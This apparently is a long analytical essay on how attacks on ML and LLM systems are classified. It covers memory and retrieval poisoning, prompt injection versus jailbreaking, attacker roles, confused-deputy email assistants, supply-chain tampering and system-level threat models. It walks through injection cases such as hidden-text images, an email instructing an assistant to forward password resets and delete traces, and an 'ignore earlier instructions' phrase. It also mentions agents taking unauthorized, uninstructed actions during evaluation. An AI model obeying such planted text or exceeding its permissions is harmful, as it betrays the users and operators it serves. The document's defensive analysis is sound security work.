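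According to NIST, most backdoors in federated learning disappear if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. But NIST also cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models survived fine-tuning by downstream users and additional safety training, so a change made at one stage of training can persist through the next.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems continue to train after their release, so the two stages run at the same time. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016 that an adversary can slowly alter such a model with the inputs it receives in use, and that people had often seen this in spam and intrusion detection. NIST describes three incidents:

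- Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through.
- Attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) through a popular virus-sharing platform, so that VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, would misclassify the family.

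NIST points out that in all three, the attackers made their samples after the model's first release and relied on its later updates. These would be deployment attacks if classified by calendar date, but training attacks if classified by effect.

The conflict goes away if the stage is defined relative to a version of the model. Suppose a spam filter retrains every week, and let fₖ be the version running in week k. An email that arrives in week k is an input to fₖ and a training example for fₖ₊₁, so it can be both an attempt at evasion against fₖ and poisoning against fₖ₊₁. Even if fₖ blocks the email, training on it may help the spammer's next message get past fₖ₊₁.

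The interval between versions is the time an operator has to check new training data and compare the new version with the old one before switching. For a weekly filter, that is seven days. Tay learned in real time, so its operator had almost no time to do either.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), which covers brain-computer interfaces (devices that decode signals from the nervous system), adds a category to account for continual updating. Alongside training-time attacks, it lists "ML pipeline attacks", which target the infrastructure for deploying and retraining models and exploit the devices' routine updates. A separate category makes sense here because an attacker who can push a false update doesn't need to poison any data.

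Barreno's older influence axis handles continual learning more easily because it classifies attacks by whether the attacker influenced training, regardless of when. The lifecycle and influence axes can also disagree about attacks made during training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) lists "data access attacks" among training-phase attacks, in which the attacker tries to obtain the confidential training set to build a substitute model. Data access attacks don't affect what the original model learns, so they are exploratory on the influence axis.

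### Memory and retrieval stores

Many agents now write notes to a memory and read them in later sessions. An attacker who gets false information into that memory changes how the agent behaves without training anything. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that a jailbreak affects only the current response, while a poisoned memory entry can influence the agent each time the agent retrieves it.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) has a formal model that helps to separate the three times. Let Mₜ be the contents of the memory after session t, with an empty memory at the start. Before each session, the agent retrieves

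cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the user's prompt and ρ is the retrieval mechanism. The test ψ(τₜ) equals 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's objective in session τₜ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned web page in session s. The attacker's access time is no later than s, and if the agent saves the poison, the change appears in Mₛ. Retrieval happens before each session, so session s + 1 is the first that can start with the poisoned memory. The harm shows in whichever session first has ψ = 1. If that is session s itself, the attack is an ordinary indirect prompt injection and the memory played no part.

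The delay before a poisoned memory causes harm depends on what users ask. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often the memory manager retrieved poisoned entries in new conversations after the attack had planted them. It retrieved them 90–95% of the time, depending on the model, when the user's question was close to the attacker's goal, but only 3–8% of the time when the question was far from it. If one question in 50 concerns the poisoned subject and retrieval works 90% of the time, on-topic questions will retrieve the entry about once in every 56 questions asked. An operator who checks an agent's behaviour for a day or two after a suspicious session could easily see no sign of the attack.

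The agent's design also affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, and found that instructions written in one session influenced later sessions in every class of attack, without any further action by the attacker. HERMES was much more vulnerable. It copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is present whatever the user asks.

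Studies of these attacks often report one success rate for getting the entry into memory, which is the change, and another for achieving the attacker's aim, which is the harm. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that worked through ordinary queries. The attack's designers claimed over 95% success at injection and over 70% at the final aim on most datasets. The 2026 paper cautions that those tests mostly used idealized settings, so the rates on working systems may be lower.

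Documents in a retrieval store work in a similar way, except that an outsider usually writes them and the agent doesn't have to decide to save them. NIST describes an optimization framework called Phantom, which showed that a single poisoned document could make a model serve several attacker aims. NIST calls this "knowledge base poisoning" and classifies it as indirect prompt injection, a deployment-stage attack, although it defines poisoning as an attack on training. The inconsistency is harmless unless someone concludes from the word "poisoning" that the operator must retrain the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that some incidents require deleting or quarantining memories and others require retraining. The operator can tell which is needed from what changed and when.

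### Testing before release

NIST's "testing data control" and "testing time" refer to a model in use, not to the tests a developer runs before release.

The two-stage split has no separate stage for those tests. *Landseer* (2026) puts them in their own stage between training and deployment, and notes that developers may adjust the model further in response to the results. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 19 steps in a model's life, including one for evaluation and another for security testing, but groups them into five phases, none of them for testing.

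An attacker can exploit this stage. Suppose a company picks its supplier by testing several models on a set of questions, and one supplier obtains the questions and trains on them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the general problem benchmark contamination and warn that models may memorize public test sets, which leads people to overestimate their robustness. The attack mainly changes the buyer's estimate of the model, and the harm appears after the purchase, when the model gets questions it wasn't trained on.

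An attacker could also corrupt the developer's test set, so that the developer keeps the wrong version of the model or makes a good one worse. This would influence what the final model learns without touching the training data, so neither of the two stages describes it well. Harm can also arise during an evaluation without any outside attacker. For example, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions in training or evaluation.

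### Stages run by different organizations

Within a single company, the stage of an attack indicates roughly which team should deal with it. NIST points out that in generative AI, different organizations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. In that case, the stage indicates which organization was in a position to prevent the attack.

The travel company's booking assistant runs on an open-weight model whose developer, another company, collected the data and pretrained and aligned the model. A website distributes the files, the travel company writes the system prompt and sets the tools' permissions, and review sites decide who may post the texts that the assistant reads. If a phrase planted in the training data makes the assistant grant refunds, the travel company sees the refunds but not the training data. The developer, which has the data, learns of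 the refunds only if the travel company reports them.

This division weakens some defences. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a poisoning attack discovered at deployment back to the malicious training examples. Forensics requires the training set, so the travel company can't do this alone. The developer also can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. The travel company can still block the phrase, switch to another model or require a person to approve refunds. The last measure is an example of NIST's suggestion to treat models as untrusted components and design applications so that attacker-controlled outputs do less damage.

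The developer was best placed to prevent the change, but the travel company decided to let the assistant grant refunds without approval. Recording only "training stage" would make the developer seem responsible for everything. A fairer record would list the access, the change and the harm separately, and name the organization in control at each time.

This mixing of time and responsibility affects the label "supply chain" most. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use it both for a stage, in which people package and distribute models, and for a type of attacker, who can tamper with model files, software packages, plug-ins or tool descriptions. A tampered tool description takes effect only when an agent uses the tool, several stages after packaging.

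NIST's index has the same difficulty on another axis. Four of its main headings are attacker goals, but the fifth, supply chain attacks, is a route to any of the four. The only entry under it is model poisoning, which the index also lists under availability and integrity for predictive AI. NIST's section on the generative AI supply chain also covers poisoned data, including the purchase of expired domains, a method that earlier sections of its taxonomy would call training data control.

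The route by which an attack arrives is a poor guide to when it causes harm. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) considers malicious model files that compromise the computer of the person who downloads them. The harm may occur when that person loads the file, runs the model or trains it further. Training here comes after distribution, because the victim is training a model that somebody else made. A supply chain entry in a taxonomy therefore also needs to specify whose lifecycle the stages refer to and at which stage the component acts.

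## Adversary role: users, content authors, operators and suppliers

The lifecycle stage of an attack shows which organization could have prevented it, but not who carried it out. Early taxonomies had little need to specify the attacker's role. The formal game that Barreno and colleagues described has only two players, a defender and an attacker. In spam filtering, the spammer is an outsider, while the filter's maker, the company that installs it and the person who reads the mail all want spam blocked.

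Language model applications split the defender's side into several parties, any of which may attack another. For example, an accountant might use an assistant that reads her email, summarizes it and sends replies when she asks. A small software company runs the assistant, using a model that a larger company trained and a calendar plug-in from a third firm. Anyone who knows the accountant's address can send her text that the model will read. All of these parties can influence the model by giving it text, and it receives all the text in one sequence. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the website's software runs it.

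A threat model for such an application has to state the attacker's role, meaning a party's position in the application. The role determines what the party can normally do and what others trust it with.

### Five roles

- User: the person the application works for. The accountant can type requests and read the answers. The operator trusts her with her own mailbox, but not with the system prompt or other customers' mail. She can harm the operator, other customers and the people she writes to.
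- Content author: whoever wrote material that the assistant reads, such as an email, an attachment or a web page. Content authors can put text in front of the model but normally see no reply. Nobody has given them any authority over the assistant. They can harm the user and, through her account, her contacts.
- Operator: whoever deploys the application. The software company writes the system prompt, chooses the model and tools, and keeps the logs. Users trust it with everything in their mailboxes, so it can harm all of them at once, along with the people who write to them.
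- Supplier: whoever provides the model, its data or its tools. Suppliers decide what a component does and can change it with an update. Operators trust the component to match its description. A dishonest supplier can harm every operator that uses the component, and their customers too.
- Insider: an employee or contractor of the operator or a supplier. Insiders have access to logs, settings or model files, which their employer trusts them to use for a particular job. They can harm their employer and anyone their employer could harm.

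Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's June 2026 survey defines seven attacker models, mostly by access. Each corresponds roughly to one or two of the roles.

| Attacker model in the survey | Access | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box prompt user | Sends prompts, sees outputs | User |
| Adaptive query adversary | Sends many queries and learns from the replies | User |
| External-content adversary | Controls pages, emails or files that the system may read | Content author |
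| Corpus or data adversary | Influences training or evaluation data | Content author or supplier |
| Fine-tuning adversary | Provides fine-tuning data or model updates | User of a fine-tuning service, or supplier |
| Supply-chain adversary | Tampers with model files, packages or plug-ins | Supplier |
| Insider or operator | Has privileged access to logs, prompts, data or settings | Insider or operator |

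The survey's first two threat models differ in the attacker's capability, meaning how many queries the attacker sends and how they use the replies. The external-content and corpus threat models can describe the same person with the same web page. The external-content threat model applies if a model reads the page during use, and the corpus threat model applies if it reads the page during training.

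Combining insiders and operators in one category causes more trouble. For this adversary model, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list attacks including data theft, unsafe policy changes and abuse of logs. The defences are separation of duties, audit logs, access control, approval workflows and key management. These may stop an employee who reads the accountant's mail, but the operator controls all of them, so they don't protect her if the company itself decides to read it.

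### Who can attack whom

The next table gives one example attack involving the email assistant for each pair of attacker and victim. "Outsiders" are people who don't use the assistant, including those who wrote the mail in the inbox.

| Attacker | Against users | Against the operator | Against suppliers | Against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Saves a false note in a memory that several users share | Makes the assistant reveal its system prompt | Copies the model through queries | Gets the assistant to write fraudulent letters |
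| Content author | Sends an email that makes the assistant forward private mail | Sends an email that sets off long, costly tasks | Plants web pages to poison the next model's training data | Sends an email that makes the assistant mail copies of it to the user's contacts |
| Operator | Writes a system prompt that steers users to products whose makers pay for it | None known; against a rival's assistant, an operator acts as a user | Fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing requests | Builds profiles of the people who write to users |
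| Supplier | Publishes a plug-in that copies every message | Publishes a model file that runs hidden code on the operator's servers | Writes a tool description that steers the model away from a rival's tool | Publishes a backdoored model that adds fraudulent links to replies |
| Insider | Reads users' mail in the logs | Deletes logs | Leaks model weights that the operator holds under licence | Edits the system prompt so that replies carry propaganda |

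NIST's names for prompting attacks cover only the first two rows, where the attacker is either the system's primary user or a third party whose victim is often that user.

NIST's taxonomy still has no separate axis for roles. According to NIST's November 2026 notice, the draft of the next edition focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them, but the draft's abstract lists the same kinds of axes as before. The capability axis largely takes the place of a role axis, since users have query access and content authors have resource control.

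NIST's distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection works badly when users submit text that someone else wrote. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) describes an image that looks like a blank square but contains off-white text on a white background. When its creator uploaded it and asked GPT-4 what it said, the model followed the hidden instructions, replying that it didn't know and mentioning a sale at a cosmetics shop. Willison also mentions a similar attack that someone else made with an image of a résumé. If a recruiter uploads such a résumé, the hidden instructions arrive through the recruiter's query access, but the applicant wrote them. This isn't a direct attack in NIST's sense, because the recruiter is not the attacker. It also fits awkwardly under indirect injection, which NIST defines as working through resource control "rather than through user-provided input". Recording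 the author's role resolves this, because the applicant is a content author however the file arrives.

### One text, three names

Suppose an assistant reads text instructing it to ignore its earlier instructions and ask everyone in the address book to confirm their password. The correct name for the attack depends on who wrote the text, what it bypasses and who is harmed.

| Who wrote the text | What it gets past | Who suffers | Name |
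|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant, who wants the passwords | The model's training to refuse fraud | Her contacts | Jailbreak |
| The accountant, testing how much she can send | The operator's system prompt, which bans mass mailings | The operator, when mail services start blocking it | Direct prompt injection |
| A stranger, in an email that she asks the assistant to summarize | The task she gave the assistant | The accountant and her contacts | Indirect prompt injection |
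| The operator's security tester, using invented contacts | Nothing, since the owner approved it | Nobody | Not an attack |

A filter that examines only the words would treat all four cases alike. To tell them apart, an operator needs a record of who supplied the text and what that person was allowed to do.

The names of these attacks are also in dispute. NIST starts with the attacker, and its broad category is the direct prompting attack, which a user carries out through query access. This category includes jailbreaks, which are intended to get around restrictions on the model's output, and direct prompt injections, in which the user's instructions come after higher-trust ones, such as the operator's system prompt. An attack can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection.

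Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection". *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) reserves it for attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. If the application doesn't join the two, an attack on the model is not prompt injection, whatever its effect. Willison uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to defeat safety filters built into the model itself. He later described the issue more broadly, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, as mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context.

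| Case | NIST | Willison |
|---|---|---|
| The user of a model with no system prompt obtains a fraudulent letter | Direct prompting attack: jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| The accountant gets the assistant to print its system prompt | Direct prompting attack: direct prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| The accountant gets past a ban on political messages in the system prompt | Direct prompting attack: both kinds | Prompt injection |
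| A stranger's email makes the assistant forward mail | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |

NIST's definition makes it easy to see who the attacker is, which helps an operator decide whose account to close. Willison's definition makes it clearer that the last three cases have the same cause, and it also shows that the damage depends on what the application can do. In his example, a user who makes a translation app write like a pirate harms nobody, but the same weakness in an assistant with access to private mail is serious.

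Willison's strongest argument for separating prompt injection from jailbreaking is that a defence against one may not stop the other. A company might buy a "prompt injection detector" that its vendor trained on jailbreaks. The detector could stop a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a bedtime story, yet let through an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. That email contains nothing offensive or dangerous in itself, and is harmful only because a stranger wrote it and the assistant can read the user's mail.

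Willison concedes that the categories overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in a system prompt, so a user can jailbreak them by prompt injection, and jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection. He reports a 2025 study in which fourteen researchers tested twelve published defences against jailbreaking or prompt injection. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Similar search methods worked for both kinds of attack, which suggests that the distinction matters more for judging consequences than for predicting which techniques will work.

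Hashemi Natanzi and Tang take a middle position. They define jailbreaking by its result, a violation of safety policies, and prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the system treats the attacker's content as instructions. A jailbreak can then be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. This is the most flexible of the three accounts, but one attack can easily fit both definitions. An analyst who records the author, the victim and whether the software mixed trusted with untrusted text can apply any of the three.

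### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The standard example in computer security is a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, on a shared computer. The compiler has permission to write to the billing file because it records what each customer owes there. A customer without access to that file asks the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills without the customer having to break through any protection.

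The email assistant is in the same position. A stranger can't open the accountant's mailbox but can send text to the assistant, which can. In a 2023 talk, Willison described an email that asks an assistant called Marvin to find password-reset messages, forward them to the attacker, and then delete both the forwarded copies and the email itself. Researchers have also found such a weakness in a commercial product. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. It was "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to click anything.

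The idea also helps separate prompting attacks by whose authority the attacker borrows. The stranger borrows the accountant's authority. NIST describes users who manipulate an agent's tools so that it runs their commands on the operator's database, which borrows the operator's authority. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter usually borrows nobody's authority, since the letter needs no access that the writer lacks. In that case the chatbot has broken its developer's rules but isn't a confused deputy.

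One tool's output can also lead an agent to misuse another tool. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this "cross-tool confused deputy" among the weaknesses of agents. In the running example, the calendar plug-in could return an appointment whose description contains instructions to send mail. The plug-in's maker has no permission to send mail as the accountant, but the assistant does.

In ordinary software, a program can check each request against the permissions of the person who made it. This is hard to do when one model reads everyone's text together, so designers limit what the deputy can do. The Agents Rule of Two, which the technology company Meta published in October 2025, names three properties:

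- the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of them in any session, unless a person supervises it or its actions pass some other reliable check. The email assistant has all three, so under this rule it needs one of these safeguards.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to a diagram that labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things "safe", because that combination can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

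### Operators and suppliers as attackers

An operator who wants to harm users doesn't need to attack the system in the usual sense, because it already controls the system prompt. NIST describes a demonstration in which planted instructions made a chatbot persuade its user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then leaked. NIST's taxonomy treats this as a privacy compromise when an outsider plants the instructions, but it has no obvious category for an operator who writes the same instructions into the system prompt. Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack has the same gap, because it lets the system's owner decide what is authorized.

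In a well-known insider case from May 2025, the chatbot Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI, which both develops and operates Grok, said that someone had changed its system prompt without authorization. If xAI's management had ordered the same edit, users would have seen the same replies, but outside lists of attacks probably would not have included it. xAI responded in part by publishing Grok's system prompts, which also helps protect users from the operator, provided that the published prompts are the ones in use.

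Suppliers can attack people who have never heard of them. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that a new version of postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send mail through the email service Postmark, secretly copied every message to an address belonging to the package's publisher. The publisher had no connection with Postmark, and earlier versions of the package had worked normally. The attack involved no prompt injection, since the model chose the right tool and the tool sent the mail as the user wanted. An operator who installed the update had no reason to suspect a problem.

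Malicious models are harder to inspect than malicious plug-ins. A reviewer could have found the line that copied the messages by reading the plug-in's code, but NIST warns that organizations may not be able to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. It also cites theoretical work on hidden behaviours that nobody could detect in a finished model. If a model had such behaviours, operators would have to rely on the supplier's honesty, and NIST adds that guarding against insiders throughout the supply chain would become more important.

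Tool suppliers have started to receive more attention. Leung and colleagues list 55 AI threats, ten of which concern agent skills, the add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Their threat categories include agents, infrastructure, supply chain and human misuse, but not operators. That makes some sense in a study of insurance, since operators are often the insurer's customers and policies usually exclude deliberate harm. A list used to protect users would need to include operators.

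### Rankings of whose instructions prevail

Some model developers publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow, and these rules in effect define a set of roles. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts the supplier's rules (OpenAI's own) first, then instructions from the operator (the developer of an application), then those from the user. Content authors come last, because quoted text, retrieved documents and tool results have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude has a broadly similar order. It lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against the users' basic interests.

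Ranking roles by authority settles conflicts between them, such as when the accountant asks for a summary and a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward her mail. It doesn't settle conflicts within a role, so it can't help if the accountant pastes the stranger's email into her message without marking it as a quotation, because both texts then have a user's authority. Similarly, software usually gives the model a plug-in's description alongside the operator's instructions, so a dishonest plug-in maker may benefit from the operator's rank. A ranking written by the model's developer also can't protect anyone from that developer.

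Getting a model to apply an order of authority is much harder than stating one, because the model must also be able to tell the roles apart. Applications label each passage with its source, and developers train models to take the label into account. According to research that Willison describes, models also judge the source by the style of the text, which the researchers call role confusion. When they rewrote attack texts to look less like the format a model expects for a role, without changing the meaning for a human reader, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

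### Shared roles and lost authorship

One party can hold more than one role, at once or in turn. A company that develops a model and runs a chatbot on it is both supplier and operator, and its employees may also be users. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access. A threat model can handle this by recording the attacker's role at each step.

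An adversary's role is harder to assign when nobody can tell who wrote a text. NIST describes malicious emails that could spread like worms, each making an assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. The second victim receives a message from a friend's real address. The friend's assistant sent it without the friend's knowledge, and a stranger wrote the original.

Agents that pass work to one another can hide the author in the same way. *How Authority Framing and Laundered Code Turn a Trusted Agentic CI/CD Pipeline* studies a chain of five agents that turns an issue, such as an outsider's bug report, into running software. The last agent receives the code from another agent rather than from the outsider. The study began with a chief technology officer who felt safe because each agent's system prompt forbade misbehaviour and the other agents would check any compromised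 agent. The researchers asked whether an outsider could make such a chain release code that leaks secrets. They conclude that security depends on how the agents are connected, where their inputs come from and who is responsible for what.

A record of origins is less likely to stay complete as such a chain gets longer, even if each step usually preserves it. If each of five steps independently preserves the record 90% of the time, the full record survives in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases.

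Official incident definitions now depend on records of who instructed an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, addresses agents that act outside their limits. It covers "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed, and so includes harm with no human adversary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model counts as instructed. Suppose an outsider's planted sentence passes through four agents and the fifth deletes a customer's files. Investigators who can trace the instruction only to the fourth agent may record the deletion as uninstructed and not look for the outsider.

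## Unit of analysis: the model or the whole system

A taxonomy's unit of analysis is what it treats as the target of an attack, either the model alone or the whole system around it. When a sentence planted by an outsider passes through several agents and the last one deletes a customer's files, the harm depends not only on a model's mistake but also on how the agents hand over work, what the last one has permission to do and whether a person checks what it does.

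### Two kinds of entry

A model-level entry describes an input and an output. For example, someone slightly alters a photo of a knife, and an image classifier labels it a spoon. A system-level entry describes a path through software, people and permissions to an effect, and the model's mistake can be one step in that path. Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of knives. A seller uploads the altered photo from an old account that the site trusts, and the classifier passes it. No moderator sees the photo because the site shows moderators only suspicious ones, and a fifteen-year-old buys the knife.

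An attack can also succeed when the model makes no mistake. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on the software that prepares images for a classifier. The preparation changes what the image shows, and the classifier correctly labels the changed image. In another case, researchers projected flat images of people in front of self-driving cars. The cars stopped because they gave priority to anything shaped like a person, as their developers intended.

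The model is a small part of most working systems. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets that an attacker could target, drawing on platforms built by Uber and Google. Besides the trained model, they include the raw data store, the labeling process, the database of model versions and the tool that watches for falling accuracy. Researchers often work with a fixed dataset on a single computer and have no version database or monitoring tool, so their experiments can't reveal attacks on either.

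### Where NIST draws the line

NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers only attacks specific to machine learning. NIST acknowledges that AI systems also face attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platforms that run the models, but considers these "to be within the scope of traditional cybersecurity taxonomies".

Its section on model extraction nevertheless includes two attacks on hardware. One uses a side channel, which is information a device leaks through physical behaviour such as its timing or power use. Batina and colleagues recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the device running them. The other is Rowhammer, in which an attacker accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Rakin and colleagues used it to extract more complex image models.

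NIST defines adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. Neither hardware attack does this. They probably belong in the taxonomy because the attacker ends up with the model. But an intruder who copies the weights file with a stolen password also ends up with the model, and under NIST's scope rule that theft is a traditional attack.

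A better reason to include the hardware attacks is that carrying them out or preventing them requires an understanding of machine learning. Someone reading electromagnetic signals has to know how a neural network computes its answers, while a password thief doesn't. This test still splits some attacks in two. If someone steals the password to a labeling tool and uses it to flip labels, the theft belongs in a traditional taxonomy and the flipped labels belong in NIST's, so an analyst needs both to classify the whole attack.

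### What attackers did to working systems

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues from universities, security companies and Meta argue that research concentrates on sophisticated attacks against isolated models, while real attackers use simple tactics against whole systems. Gradients measure how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker who can compute them knows which changes will do the most damage.

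Their first case study is Facebook's defence against spam. Research papers usually assume a single classifier that reads a post and immediately shows its author the decision. Facebook uses four layers:

- Automation: is a bot or script acting? This layer stops attackers who send many queries in a short time.
- Access: did the account get its permission to post legitimately? Many spammers use fake or stolen accounts.
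- Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by acting unusually fast?
- Application: does the content itself break a rule, such as the ban on nudity? The deep learning models that researchers usually attack work here.

A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask for a CAPTCHA or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post another time.

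The second case study concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company gave the group records from its detector, which examines screenshots of pages and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022, the detector sent analysts 9,174 uncertain cases among the 40 most commonly imitated domains. The group looked through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples, then examined the methods attackers had used to make them, sometimes several on one page.

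| Method | Uses in 100 pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images, background patterns, disguised "log in" text or masking | 27 |

None of these methods needs a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades. The group concedes that it can't prove how an attacker made any particular page. The sample also excludes any adversarial example that made the detector confident a page was harmless, because that page would never have reached the analysts. The 100 pages therefore show what attackers did when they only partly fooled the detector.

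The third case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries had two people and finished on day 42, the last day, partly because it waited to see how its rivals did. The team that used 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The team that used 9,982 had probably automated most of the work. Query counts don't measure the teams' labour, and neither does the cost formula that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed for flagged queries.

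Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed 1,549 papers published from 2019 to 2021 at four leading security conferences and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against those attacks.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focus on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Consider evasion | 52% |
| Test only deep learning | 89% |
| Use image data | 63% |
| Use malware, phishing or intrusion data | 5% |
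| Experiment on real machine learning systems | 20% |
| Never mention economics | 27% |
| Publish their source code | 51% |

Only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none of those figures included people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues don't fault any paper individually. Their complaint is that the papers as a whole leave blind spots, and they take four positions in response:

- Threat models must state what the attacker knows and can do for every component of the system.
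- Threat models must estimate costs for both the attacker and the defender.
- Practitioners and academics must work together, for instance through bug bounties or published diagrams of real systems.
- The field must encourage researchers to publish code by treating mistakes as something to learn from rather than a reason for blame.

They also want "evasion" to mean only the attacker's goal of getting something harmful past a detector. A backdoor would then be one way to achieve evasion, as would an attack that ignores the model completely. This definition would suit a system-level taxonomy, but it conflicts with NIST's, which treats evasion and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks.

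*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the group's finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may avoid gradients, but assumes that they would run a similar search using random changes instead of computed ones. If so, a gradient-based test still shows roughly which weaknesses a patient attacker could find.

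Simple tactics are popular because they work and take few resources, but defenders can make them less effective. If a phishing detector could handle blurred and stretched logos, attackers would have more reason to use methods that take more resources. The case studies are therefore good evidence of what attackers were doing around 2022 but weaker evidence of what they will do once defences improve.

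### The same hat in two places

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had already raised a similar issue when NIST (2019) asked for comments on its October 2019 draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* argue that a model can be called secure only in relation to a particular security policy, which states what a system must protect.

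SEI's example is a model that counts the people in a video and can save a small picture of each one. One organization uses it at a door that staff open with a badge and a PIN. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers waiting in line.

| | Staff door | Pharmacy line |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Only people who use a badge and PIN may enter | Only authorized people see the count, and customers' identities stay protected |
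| The model misses a person | An intruder may get in, which violates the policy | The chain plans its staffing less well, which doesn't |
| The model saves pictures | Helps with audits | Violates the policy |

Suppose the model often fails to detect people in winter hats. At the door, someone in a hat could follow an employee inside, so the weakness is a security risk. In the pharmacy, it only makes the count less accurate. According to SEI, the same is true if someone designs a hat to fool this model, because the wearer's intentions don't determine whether there is a security violation.

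A model-level entry recording that a certain hat hides its wearer is correct in both places, but only the system-level entry shows whether wearing the hat is an attack. SEI's conclusion depends on how the pharmacy words its policy. If a rival sent people in such hats so that the chain understaffed its shops, the model would misperform in a way that served the rival, which meets NIST's 2025 definition of an integrity violation. The chain could reach the same result under SEI's approach by requiring accurate counts in its policy.

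SEI also pointed out attacks on benchmark data, which a running system uses to check that it still works. An attacker who corrupts this data could make a good model look bad, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model look good. The 2019 draft had a label for making a model look worse but none for making it look better.

### From a model's failure rate to a system's

SEI notes that people can build a secure system from vulnerable parts and an insecure one from secure parts. Suppose the marketplace now has a moderator check every listing before buyers see it. A knife seller then faces three checks, with invented pass rates:

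- an account filter, which lets through 20% of the seller's attempts;
- the image classifier, which the altered photos fool 90% of the time;
- the moderator, who misses 10% of banned items.

If the checks fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

A paper about the classifier would report an attack success rate of 90%. Retraining the classifier until the photos fool it only 45% of the time would halve the whole system's rate, from 1.8% to 0.9%. Halving the share of attempts that the account filter lets through would have the same effect and might be cheaper.

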